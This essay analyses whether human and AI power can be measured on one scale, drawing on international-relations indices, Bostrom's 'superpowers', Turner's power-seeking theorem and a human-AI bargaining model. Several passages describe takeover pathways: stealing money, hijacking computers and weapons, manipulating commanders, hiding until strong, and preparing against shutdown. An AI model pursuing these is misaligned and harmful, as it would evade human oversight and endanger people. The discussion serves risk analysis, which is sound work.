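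Guzzini describes an older version of this dispute. The French political scientist Raymond Aron objected that power could not serve as a common standard of value in world politics because nothing there works like money. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, answered that diplomats had repeatedly agreed on who was stronger. Guzzini points out that such an agreement is a convention, which holds only as long as the parties accept it. Humans and AI systems do not yet have such a convention.

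### How many kinds of power there are

Anyone who wants to add kinds of power together needs a list of them. The best known comes from the sociologist Michael Mann. In the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), Mann distinguishes four sources:

- Ideological power, which comes from control over meaning, norms and ritual.
- Economic power, which comes from organising production and exchange.
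- Military power, which comes from organised force.
- Political power, which comes from the central administration of a territory.

Many people would merge military and political power, but Mann keeps them apart because many states in history did not control most of the armed force on their own land. He also denies that any one source of power is always the most important. Each kind of power also runs through networks with different boundaries, so the networks don't combine into one neatly bounded society. In medieval Europe, for example, the Church had authority across the continent, while no king ruled more than part of it.

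*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites Mann but lists five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Epistemic power is control over data and over what counts as fact, and narrative power is the ability to shape how people interpret those facts. Authoritative power rests on consent. The paper applies this list to four actors: people, the state, enterprises and AI. It treats some AI systems as actors because other actors already have to organise their behaviour around them and can't easily bypass them, as when a bank freezes an account because of an automated fraud alert. This claim is about how AI functions in society and doesn't require AI to be conscious.

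They find AI's power most obvious at present in the epistemic and narrative columns. Under physical power, they list entries such as robotics and control of machinery for AI, and the army and the police for the state. But they add that their scheme allows for an AI that dominates all five kinds of power, and that epistemic power tends to extend to the others.

Any total depends on which list of kinds of power is used, even when the power itself stays the same. Suppose AI held 90 percent of all power over information and 10 percent of every other kind, and each kind on the list counted equally. On Mann's list, which has four kinds and puts information under ideological power, AI would have 30 percent of the total. On the list in *The Digital Gorilla*, where two of the five kinds are about information, it would have 42 percent.

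Calculating a human share from the four actors is also difficult because it means adding together people, states and enterprises, which spend much of their effort constraining one another. A government's power to censor its citizens is power held by humans, but it doesn't help humanity against an AI and may make things worse. If a dictator used AI to take power from everyone else, the human total might not change. The AI total has the same problem if, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues expect, there are many AI actors with different designs and uses. Adding up the power on each side makes sense only if its members act together, or if the sum leaves out their power over each other.

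### Weights depend on goals

Even when people agree on which kinds of power to count and who belongs to each side, neither side naturally ranks higher if each has more of some kind of power. Suppose AI holds 90 percent of technical power and 20 percent of legal authority, and humans hold the rest. Combining these shares into one number requires a weight for each kind of power, and sensible weights depend on what the power is for.

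| Purpose | Weight on technical power | Weight on legal authority | AI's total | Humans' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a vaccine | 0.9 | 0.1 | 83 | 17 |
| No particular purpose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| Changing a constitution | 0.1 | 0.9 | 27 | 73 |

Humans have the higher total whenever technical power gets a weight below about 43 percent. Even the equal weights in the middle row depend on a judgment that the two kinds of power matter equally for whatever people and AI systems want to do.

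The weights matter much less if one side leads by a large margin on everything. If AI held between 92 and 97 percent of every kind of power, its overall share would also be between 92 and 97 percent whatever the weights, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers that go into it. So the tipping argument doesn't need a common scale if AI ends up far ahead on every kind of power, but it then depends on the premise that capability converts into every kind of power.

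Adding also requires that more of one kind of power make up for less of another, which it often can't. An AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon and still need a factory to make it and a regulator's permission to sell it. More design skill would not replace that permission. For a goal like this, multiplying the kinds of power is more realistic than adding them, because a side with none of one necessary kind then gets a score of zero, however much it has of the others.

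Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, found a rigorous way to get a single number. Their paper is one of the main formal treatments of why AI systems might seek power. Leaving out some rescaling, they define the power of an agent in a given position as

power = average, over many possible goals, of the best result the agent can get from that position

So an agent is powerful if it is well placed to achieve whatever goals it might have. The definition requires a probability distribution over goals, which sets how much each possible goal counts in the average. This distribution serves the same purpose as the weights in the table.

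Whether humans or an AI have more power can depend on the goals used to value outcomes. Suppose an AI can bring about any one of three outcomes (a cure, a satellite network or a fortune), while humans can bring about only a new constitution. If the value of each outcome is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the AI's power is 0.75 (the expected value of the best of three) and the humans' is 0.5. Now suppose the goals come from people who care a lot about self-government, so the value of a constitution is drawn uniformly between 0.8 and 1. The humans' power rises to 0.9, which is more than the AI's, even though what each side can do hasn't changed.

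Turner and colleagues knew that the distribution matters, and their main results hold for most distributions in a precise sense. In the example, if someone takes any goal that gives the four outcomes different values and rearranges those values in every possible way, the AI can reach the best outcome in three quarters of the cases. This is a good reason to think that more options usually mean more power, but it depends on how people count options. If there were five possible constitutions and each counted as a separate outcome, humans would have more options than the AI. The argument also gives all the rearranged goals equal weight, although some goals are much more common than others in practice.

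The measure concerns one agent's "power to" and treats any other agents as part of the environment. The number for an AI therefore depends on how people are assumed to respond, and the numbers for the two sides needn't add up to a fixed total. The two can be compared without assumptions about their goals only when one side can do everything the other can. For example, if an AI can bring about everything that humans can and more, it has at least as much power under every distribution over goals.

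### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The results of contests don't always form a ranking, so we can't always avoid the problem of weights by calling one party more powerful than another when it reliably wins.

Three hypothetical parties have scores for wealth, force and information, and in a contest between any two of them, the one ahead on at least two scores wins. A scores 3, 2 and 1, B scores 2, 1 and 3, and C scores 1, 3 and 2. A beats B on wealth and force, B beats C on wealth and information, and C beats A on force and information. All three have the same total, so adding up the scores would predict three draws. Other ways of combining the scores into one number could get two of the three results right but never all three, because any number that ranked A above B and B above C would also rank A above C.

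Such cycles could protect a weaker party, since an AI that beat its strongest rivals might still lose to someone those rivals could beat. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) studied how common cycles are at different levels of skill by generating many strategies of varying quality for nine two-player games and recording which beat which. It hypothesized that the strategies form a shape like a spinning top, where height represents overall skill and the width at each height represents how many strategies beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where the players are bad in similar ways, widest in the middle, and narrow again near the best possible play, where few weaknesses remain to exploit.

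This evidence mostly weakens the hope that cycles will protect humans. Cycles occur mostly among players at similar levels, so a player who is far enough ahead beats almost everyone below, and one number describes the situation fairly well. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, by Ricky Sanjaya and colleagues, later analysed more than a billion games between human players and again found the shape of a spinning top.

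But Go has an exception. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go system that plays far better than any human. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat it. KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the program, and the program beats KataGo. A human expert also learned the program's strategy and used it to beat superhuman systems without a computer's help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested several defenses against such attacks and found that newly trained attackers could beat all of them.

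So a player with far greater general skill won't necessarily win every match. But the attackers had advantages that people might not have against a superintelligence. They could practise against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its defeats, and losing did them no harm. Go also has fixed rules and a single prize. Outside games, the stronger side can often choose which contest to enter, and may be able to avoid the few it would lose.

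### What happened when people added up the power of states

The most widely used index of national power is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which David Singer and colleagues developed for the Correlates of War project in the 1960s and 1970s. A state's score is the simple average of its shares of six world totals: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending.

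The equal weights have odd consequences. China makes more than half of the world's steel, and this alone gives it about nine points out of a hundred. The index has ranked China above the United States since the 1990s, when few people would have said China was the stronger country. Computing power, satellites and patents count only through their effects on things like energy consumption.

In *World Power Assessment* (1975), Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official, tried to include less tangible things in a measure of countries' power. He added scores for population and territory, the economy and the military, then multiplied the result by the sum of a score for strategy and one for national will. The United States scored 35 and the Soviet Union 67.5. As Baldwin points out, Cline gave high strategy scores to countries with clear plans for expansion, so the Soviet Union got 0.8 and the United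 States only 0.3. Because the strategy score was part of the multiplier, that one judgement changed the value given to every soldier and factory. Late in the book, Cline describes his own preferred strategy for the United States and admits that it had been implicit all along.

Scholars often use the ratio of two states' CINC scores to measure which is stronger. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel tested how well this ratio predicts who wins military disputes and found it barely better than guessing. They then used machine-learning methods on the same underlying data to learn from past disputes how to combine the components. The resulting measure predicted outcomes about ten times better than the ratio did. Using it in place of the ratio in 18 earlier studies also improved the results.

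The components of CINC contain a lot of information about who wins, so the trouble lies mainly in taking their simple average. But the better measure gives the chances that one particular state will win, lose or reach a stalemate in a military dispute with another, not a quantity of power that a state has. In Dahl's terms, it specifies both the scope and the domain. It doesn't show which of the two states has more power over trade rules or public opinion.

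Michael Beckley (2018) defends a much simpler measure in *The Power of Nations*, which multiplies a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person. He argues that a large population produces a lot but also uses up a lot, because a state has to feed, police and protect its people before it can spend anything on competing with others. Suppose one country has a billion people and a GDP of 10 trillion dollars, and another has 100 million people and a GDP of 5 trillion. The first has the larger economy, but on Beckley's measure the second is two and a half times as powerful. Beckley found that the measure did better than GDP or CINC at picking the winners of past wars and disputes, and at tracking the rise and fall of great powers.

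A single number can therefore be useful for judging which of two states would win a long struggle. It is less clear whether Beckley's formula would work for AI. AI systems have no population in the ordinary sense, and the costs of running them are very different from those of keeping people alive. If anything, the idea behind the formula implies an advantage for AI, which might be able to spend a larger share of its output on gaining more resources.

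Nicholas Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, is sceptical of all such totals. He argues that indices like CINC were designed to help scholars explain broad patterns of rivalry, and that it is a category mistake to read them as measures of a state's general ability to impose its will. Many of the inputs are also poor substitutes for what they are supposed to measure. Military spending rises when a project runs over budget or officials steal the money, and neither makes a country stronger. When Nigeria updated the way it calculated GDP in 2014, the figure rose by 89 percent. Beckley's formula in effect squares GDP, so on that measure Nigeria would have become more than three and a half times as powerful without anything in the country changing.

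Kitchen thinks adding works when the components are similar and can substitute for one another. This is most often true in economics, finance and technology, which he calls "domains" and Baldwin would call scopes, because people can put a price on the components there. It is much less clear that ships, tanks, satellites and cyber weapons belong in one military total, unless the analyst specifies what sort of war they are for. A total across all kinds of power is therefore meaningful if the kinds convert easily into one another, or if a single issue matters so much that every kind can be weighed by what it contributes to that issue. Baldwin and Guzzini name the same two conditions.

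The second condition might hold between humans and AI in an all-out war for survival, when votes and patents would matter only as far as they helped someone win. There is less reason to think it would hold in peacetime. People who assume such a war is coming and prepare only for that may also weaken themselves in other ways. Baldwin makes this objection to worst-case planning in general, arguing that a country that prepares for complete self-sufficiency, for example, may lose bargaining power in trade negotiations.

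Carroll and Kenkel could learn how to combine the components of power because there is a record of nearly two centuries of disputes between states, with known winners and losers. There is no such record for humans and AI, so for now anyone who puts a number on their relative power has to choose how much weight to give each component. Kitchen recommends war games and other simulations to work out what an advantage is worth in practice. Such a simulation can't produce a general ranking, but its organisers have to decide who is trying to get whom to do what.

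## Whether superior intelligence converts into every other kind of power

The tipping argument does not require a common scale if its second premise is true: that capability converts into wealth, armed force, public support and everything else people compete for. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the best-known case for this premise.

### Six abilities that could lead to one another

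Bostrom expects AI systems to differ a lot in their skills, and he picks out six that would be especially useful to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. He calls them superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the chapter, lists what each would be for:

- Intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent.
- Strategising: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
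- Social manipulation: escaping human control, winning support and influencing what people do.
- Hacking: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control.
- Technology research: creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity: earning money to spend on the takeover.

An AI that starts with one kind of power might acquire the rest. If it is very good at AI research, for example, it can give itself social skills. Readers discussing the chapter thought intelligence amplification mattered most, but one pointed out that an AI with enough social skill could get human researchers to improve it, and that an AI with enough money might also find a way to improve.

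*Superintelligence 5*, the guide to an earlier chapter, gives a more general version of the claim. A superintelligence made of many well-organised smaller minds is best at work that splits into parallel parts, while one of higher quality can do intellectual tasks that people can't do at all. Bostrom says these systems differ in their "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the other.

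Indirect reach leaves out how long the conversion takes, what resources it requires and what everyone else does in the meantime. It also concerns converting one mental ability into another, which mostly takes computing power and training. Converting an ability into a factory or an army takes land, materials and other people, so superior intelligence might not convert into every other kind of power even if mental abilities convert into one another.

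Bostrom also defines a superpower relative to other agents. If ten rival AI systems were equally brilliant at hacking, none would have the hacking superpower.

### From research to money, hardware and force

Suppose an AI that is brilliant at research but owns nothing designs a better battery in an afternoon. Somebody then has to build prototypes and charge and discharge them for months to see whether they last. A company has to raise money for a factory, satisfy the safety regulator and find customers. The profits belong to the company's owners, so the AI can spend them only if the owners let it or it gets access to the company's accounts.

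Next, the AI uses its money to get hardware. It can rent computers within minutes, but the provider can cut off its access. Building its own data centre takes much longer because it needs construction workers, a grid connection, planning permission and a chip maker willing to sell to it.

Turning hardware into physical force is harder still, because computers can't exert force on people by themselves. The AI needs drones, robots or soldiers, and it has to test, supply and maintain them without a government noticing and stopping it.

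Better thinking speeds up only part of the work of bringing a product to market. Suppose a new battery would normally take ten years, with four years of design, three of testing, two of waiting for permits and one of building. If an AI designs it a hundred times faster, the total falls to about six years. Designing it a million times faster would save only another two weeks. A really good designer might need fewer tests, though, and could work on hundreds of products at once.

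Each step also has a quicker, illegal version. An AI could steal money, run on computers it has broken into, and take over existing weapons or manipulate the people who command them. This requires no permits or construction, but it depends on weak defences and on the AI staying hidden for long enough.

### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the inference from greater capability to greater power. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment", a form of "power to". People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. So they think comparing human and AI intelligence is the wrong place to start.

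Narayanan and Kapoor divide the usual worry into two steps, in which growing capability gives AI systems more and more power and that power then leads to a loss of human control. They think people who worry about superintelligence have largely given up on preventing the first step and hope instead to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful.

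They expect ordinary business practice to do much to keep unsafe AI out of important roles. If a company told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the company would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. They also point to self-driving cars, where Cruise took more risks than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. They offer social media as a counterexample. Its harms are much harder to trace to a particular product, and neither the market nor regulators did much about them.

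The paperclip robot is an easy case because it misbehaves while it is still weak. A system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass the same tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it, so this part of their argument depends on detection improving at least as fast as deception.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the follow-up from September 2025, argues that an AI couldn't remove many of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits are outside the system. Air traffic control, for instance, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the harm from the delay in modernising it is obvious.

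This seems right about self-improvement, but an AI has other ways to act on the outside world. It could persuade the regulator, or help a company move to a country with looser rules. Many people will also want to remove the obstacles for it. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, one of several replies to the essay, predicts that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will speed things up.

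The illegal routes are a bigger problem for the argument. In a May 2026 post for their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. It then matters whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They add that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, and that adversaries can match the leading systems within months. So slow adoption limits an AI that has to earn its money and buy its hardware, but does little to limit one that steals them. The original essay also leaves out military AI, so its argument doesn't cover the last link in the chain, from hardware to force.

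Narayanan and Kapoor are also optimistic because they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. Scott Alexander, one of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario, objected that there is no particular reason evolution would have made humans as good as possible at something like forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim wasn't about human biology, since better AI also makes the people who use it better.

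The disagreement, I think, turns on which side the tools count for.

If the AI reliably works for people, its abilities are theirs, and the combined team can't fall behind. But if it has goals of its own, the team is really two parties, and improving the AI strengthens it against the people. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises a related worry about work. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved on to jobs that used their brains, and it isn't obvious what they would do if AI took over those jobs too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would specify what AI systems should do and oversee them.

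### Persuasion

Persuasion could be a shortcut to almost everything that other people control, including money, votes and permission. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They argued that so much depends on chance in both areas that skilled people are already close to the limit.

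An earlier study examined how AI changes political views in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in the UK (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, 2025). But it was unclear whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans who were trying hard to win. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments with almost 7,000 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Several of these researchers work at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body.

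In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. Compared with that group, AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, ordinary members of the public by about 5, professional canvassers and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by about 7, and elite debaters by about 8. The debaters included four world champions, had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Some of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average rose to about 10 points, but that improvement could have been chance.

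The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This result challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas.

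In the last experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 7. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test of this kind because people often give to charity willingly, so the result doesn't refute their prediction about self-interest. But it is now much harder to believe that skilled people are near the limit of what persuasion can do.

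The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from about 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. The participants had signed up for paid surveys and typically spent 14 minutes talking with a stranger, more attention than most campaigners get.

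An AI would probably have to keep talking to people to gain lasting influence. This is plausible, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. However, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that much of this power could go to the companies that supply the models, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

### AI research done by AI

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means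 doing most of it from general instructions while a person only supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it with full autonomy.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. Claude may be biased when assessing its own role, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

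It also measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the speed had doubled. The battery example would suggest this, since even if 26 percent of the work took no time, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast if nothing else changed.

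The part of the work left to humans is shrinking, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

All this is good evidence that AI can help to produce better AI, the conversion Bostrom's readers cared about most, but weak evidence that AI gains power by doing so. Claude doesn't own the models it helps to make, just as an architect who leads a project doesn't own the finished building. Claude also works under supervision. In August, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems blocked about one in every 47,000 actions that the company's AI agents tried to take.

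Cheap work doesn't automatically bring in money. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. In their newsletter, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-writers took this as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. But they noted that the instructions were thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't released the code. Simple operating systems are also a common student exercise, so it isn't clear that anyone would pay for this one.

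### Whether capability is itself one quantity

The premise assumes that we can tell which of two systems is more capable. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" inconsistently, sometimes to mean the ability to do most of the mental tasks that people can do, and sometimes to mean a quantity that can be measured along a single dimension.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), a later version of Astra likewise came first overall across 11 fields but did badly at software engineering. Their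 test leaves out industries such as government and real estate, where they expect the best models to make less difference. That suits their purpose, but someone interested in political power would choose different industries.

A high score on the index doesn't guarantee good results on real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards they apply to people. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer versions of both, along with four other models. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

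Hong and colleagues give several reasons why performance on benchmarks differs from performance in real work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models with particular benchmarks in mind. Real work also requires a model to gather context and use tools. So even if one underlying factor explained most of the differences in benchmark scores, that factor could leave out much of what makes a system useful.

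A single number still works reasonably well when the gap is large. Astra and Fable are two points apart overall, and their scores in particular subjects differ from their overall scores by two to four points, so either can lead in a given subject. A model with an overall score of 130 and similar variation would trail both of them in every subject. A superintelligence might be that far ahead of people in every mental skill. If so, the fact that capability has several dimensions would hardly matter for the tipping argument, and the weak point would be whether those skills convert into power.

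### Delay or barrier

In these studies, AI used its abilities to change opinions, obtain small donations and do research work. In each case, people chose the goal and kept the gains. None of the studies shows an AI using its abilities to acquire money, hardware or force for itself, so that part of Bostrom's chain is still a projection.

A step that is slow only for physical reasons delays an AI without stopping it, but the delay can limit how fast the AI's advantage compounds. Suppose an AI doubles its resources in each round of turning research into money, money into hardware, and hardware into better research, and that each round takes one year of research and two of construction. Its resources grow by 26 percent a year. If research becomes instantaneous, they grow by 41 percent a year, and faster thinking can then raise growth further only by shortening construction. Even at that rate,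 the AI would have 32 times its initial resources after ten years. The human share depends on whether people, with AI systems of their own, can go through the same rounds at the same speed.

Steps that need permission are different, because waiting doesn't guarantee that permission will be granted. The requirement is a weaker barrier when more people can grant it. Suppose an AI company needs a site for an automated weapons factory, and each of 20 countries would independently refuse with a probability of 90 percent. If any one country's consent is enough, the company has an 88 percent chance of finding a site. If it needs one particular country's consent, its chance is 10 percent, and if it needs the consent of two particular countries, its chance is 1 percent.

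Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to have found a permanent barrier. They describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's, say that progress won't necessarily stop there, and decline to predict what comes after it. If they are right, people have time to build defences and change the rules, but those rules would have to survive when many of the people enforcing them get their advice from AI.

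## What humans can withhold: labor, physical resources and the power to impose costs

People can refuse an AI permission, but they can also stop repairing its data centres, refuse to sell it chips or cut off its electricity. A party's leverage is what it can withhold from another party, or the costs it can impose on them, if the two fail to agree. A weak party can have a lot of leverage. A farmer whose field lies across the only known route for a new railway can hold up a company thousands of times richer, at least until it finds another.

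Some economists, legal scholars and heads of AI companies hope that humans and AI will stay on good terms because each will need the other. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Aydin Mohseni, 2026) tests this hope with a bargaining model and concludes that the hope fails as AI grows more capable, unless the AI cares about people.

### The parts of the model

The human population and the AI population divide one unit of resources between them. The outcome depends on eight quantities:

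- Human share: the fraction of the resources that humans get. The AI gets the rest.
- Human productivity: how much good people get from each unit of resources. It is 1 before AI, and AI raises it, for example by inventing better medicines.
- Capability: how much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources.
- Independence: the fraction of its full output that the AI could still produce without anything humans supply. It runs from 0 (the AI can do nothing alone) to 1 (it doesn't need people at all).
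- Upkeep share: the smallest human share that keeps human workers, institutions and infrastructure going. Below it, the AI gets only the output it could produce alone.
- Costs of conflict: what each side loses if there is no agreement. For humans this is a fraction of their welfare before AI, and for the AI a fraction of its maximum output.
- Bargaining power: anything else that gets the AI a better deal, such as patience or speed.
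- Care: the weight the AI gives to human welfare rather than its own goal, from 0 to 1.

Human welfare in the worked examples is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is human productivity and *x* is the human share of resources. Each extra unit of resources therefore adds less welfare than the one before. Before AI, humans had all the resources and a productivity of 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI raises their productivity to 5, a fifth of the resources gives them the same welfare, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

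The model applies even without explicit negotiation, as long as each side's behaviour affects the other and the split depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating. Whether or not AI systems have feelings or desires, they only have to act as if they were pursuing goals.

### What a bargain protects

Each side will accept any deal that is better for it than no deal. Economists call the no-deal outcome the disagreement point, and it can be much worse than what a party had before it met the other. Suppose a village has always taken its water from a river, and a new factory upstream can divert all of it. If the village rejects the factory owners' terms, it gets no water. An offer of half the old water is therefore worth accepting, and the owners benefit too, but the village would have been better off if nobody had built the factory.

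If a breakdown with the AI would leave people with half their former welfare, they gain from any deal that leaves them with more than that. How much more they get depends on bargaining power. Suppose the AI has nearly all of it and the upkeep share is 0.1. The AI then pays people just enough to keep them working, which leaves their welfare at about 0.39, or 62 percent of what it was before AI. This is true even if the AI can produce nothing without them, so being indispensable doesn't guarantee people good terms.

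### How much dependence is enough

An AI that doesn't care about people will give them resources only in return for something. Mohseni proves that exchange can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

independence < 1 − (the upkeep share or the share that keeps humans as well off as before, whichever is larger)

With an upkeep share of 0.1 and a required human share of 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. If independence is 0.7, the AI can produce 70 percent of its full output alone, so it would offer people up to 30 percent of the resources for their cooperation. People need more than 20 percent, so a deal is possible. If independence is 0.85, the AI will offer at most 15 percent, and people end up with at most about five sixths of their former welfare.

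The condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability. If an AI with an independence of 0.7 becomes a thousand times more capable, it produces a thousand times more with or without people's help. Cooperation still accounts for 30 percent of its output, so the AI would still give up as much as 30 percent to keep it.

People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. If both sides have equal bargaining power and humans would lose half their welfare in a breakdown, the same example gives people about 24 percent of the resources when independence is 0.5, which is more than they need. When independence is 0.7, they get about 17 percent, which leaves them worse off than before AI, even though the AI would have accepted a deal that didn't. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. A deal that benefits both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but the AI and humans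 reached one without care in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely each outcome is.

Competition among AI systems for human partners would help people, but only up to the same limit, because no AI will give up more for cooperation than it gains from it. Comparative advantage, the principle that a less able worker can still be worth hiring, implies that independence is below 1, but not that it is below 0.8.

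### Costs humans can impose

People also have leverage if they can damage what the AI has. When the AI doesn't care about them, they can stay as well off as before only if

(1 − independence) + cost of conflict for the AI > share humans need

At full independence the first term is zero, so in the example people have to be able to destroy more than 0.2 of the AI's output. At an independence of 0.9, the AI still gains a tenth of its output from cooperation, so being able to destroy more than 0.1 is enough. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship that rests on threats alone as a mutualism, the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners, because the AI would prefer a world without people. But such a relationship could still be a partial arrangement.

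The cost is a fraction of the AI's output, so it depends on how capable the AI is. If people can destroy 10 units, they threaten half the output of an AI that produces 20, but only 1 percent of the output of one that produces 1,000. Mohseni therefore assumes that this kind of leverage shrinks as AI improves. On this account, treaties and courts also protect people only while defying them costs the AI enough.

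This assumption seems right for damage of a fixed size, such as blowing up one warehouse. Other damage grows with the size of its target. If all of an AI's data centres run on a grid that people control, switching off the grid stops everything the AI produces, whether that is 20 units or 1,000. So this leverage might last as long as the AI's output depends on something people can reach. But an AI that expected a shutdown would presumably build its own power stations and spread out its hardware. People would also suffer if they switched off a grid that runs their hospitals, which makes the threat less believable.

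### Leverage belongs to whoever can't be undercut

Suppose an AI can't function without a thousand people to carry parts around a factory. It can choose from billions, and if one group asks for too much, another will do the work for less. Mohseni shows that when any of several identical groups can supply an input, each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. If only a thousand engineers know how to run a particular chip-making machine, they have much more bargaining power. So do suppliers who form a coalition and refuse to undercut one another.

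The chip industry has had a few disputes like this. In May 2026, about 48,000 Samsung workers in South Korea were planning an 18-day strike when the company agreed to set aside 10.5 percent of its operating profit for special bonuses. Samsung makes memory chips for AI data centres, and Jin and Yang, reporting for Reuters, give the example of a memory-chip worker who could expect about $416,000. *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the agreement covered about 78,000 employees. The memory workers, whose product was hardest to do without, gained the most. Staff in Samsung's other chip divisions got much less, and a smaller union of consumer electronics workers asked a court to block the deal.

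Other groups have done less well. *You Know These AI Chips That Are Making Billions of Dollars?* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the first strike in Taiwan's chip industry, at the American company Micron in October. Only about a dozen workers took part for one day. One of the two unions then signed an agreement that included no share of the profits, while members of the other, which represents about 2,300 people, voted overwhelmingly to reject it. When two groups of suppliers bargain separately, the company can settle with the one that asks for less.

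Workers with scarce skills can get higher pay even without a strike. Electricians in Abilene, Texas, have been leaving their jobs for data-centre sites that pay at least three times as much, according to Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). But more people can train as electricians if the pay stays that high, so this leverage may last only a few years.

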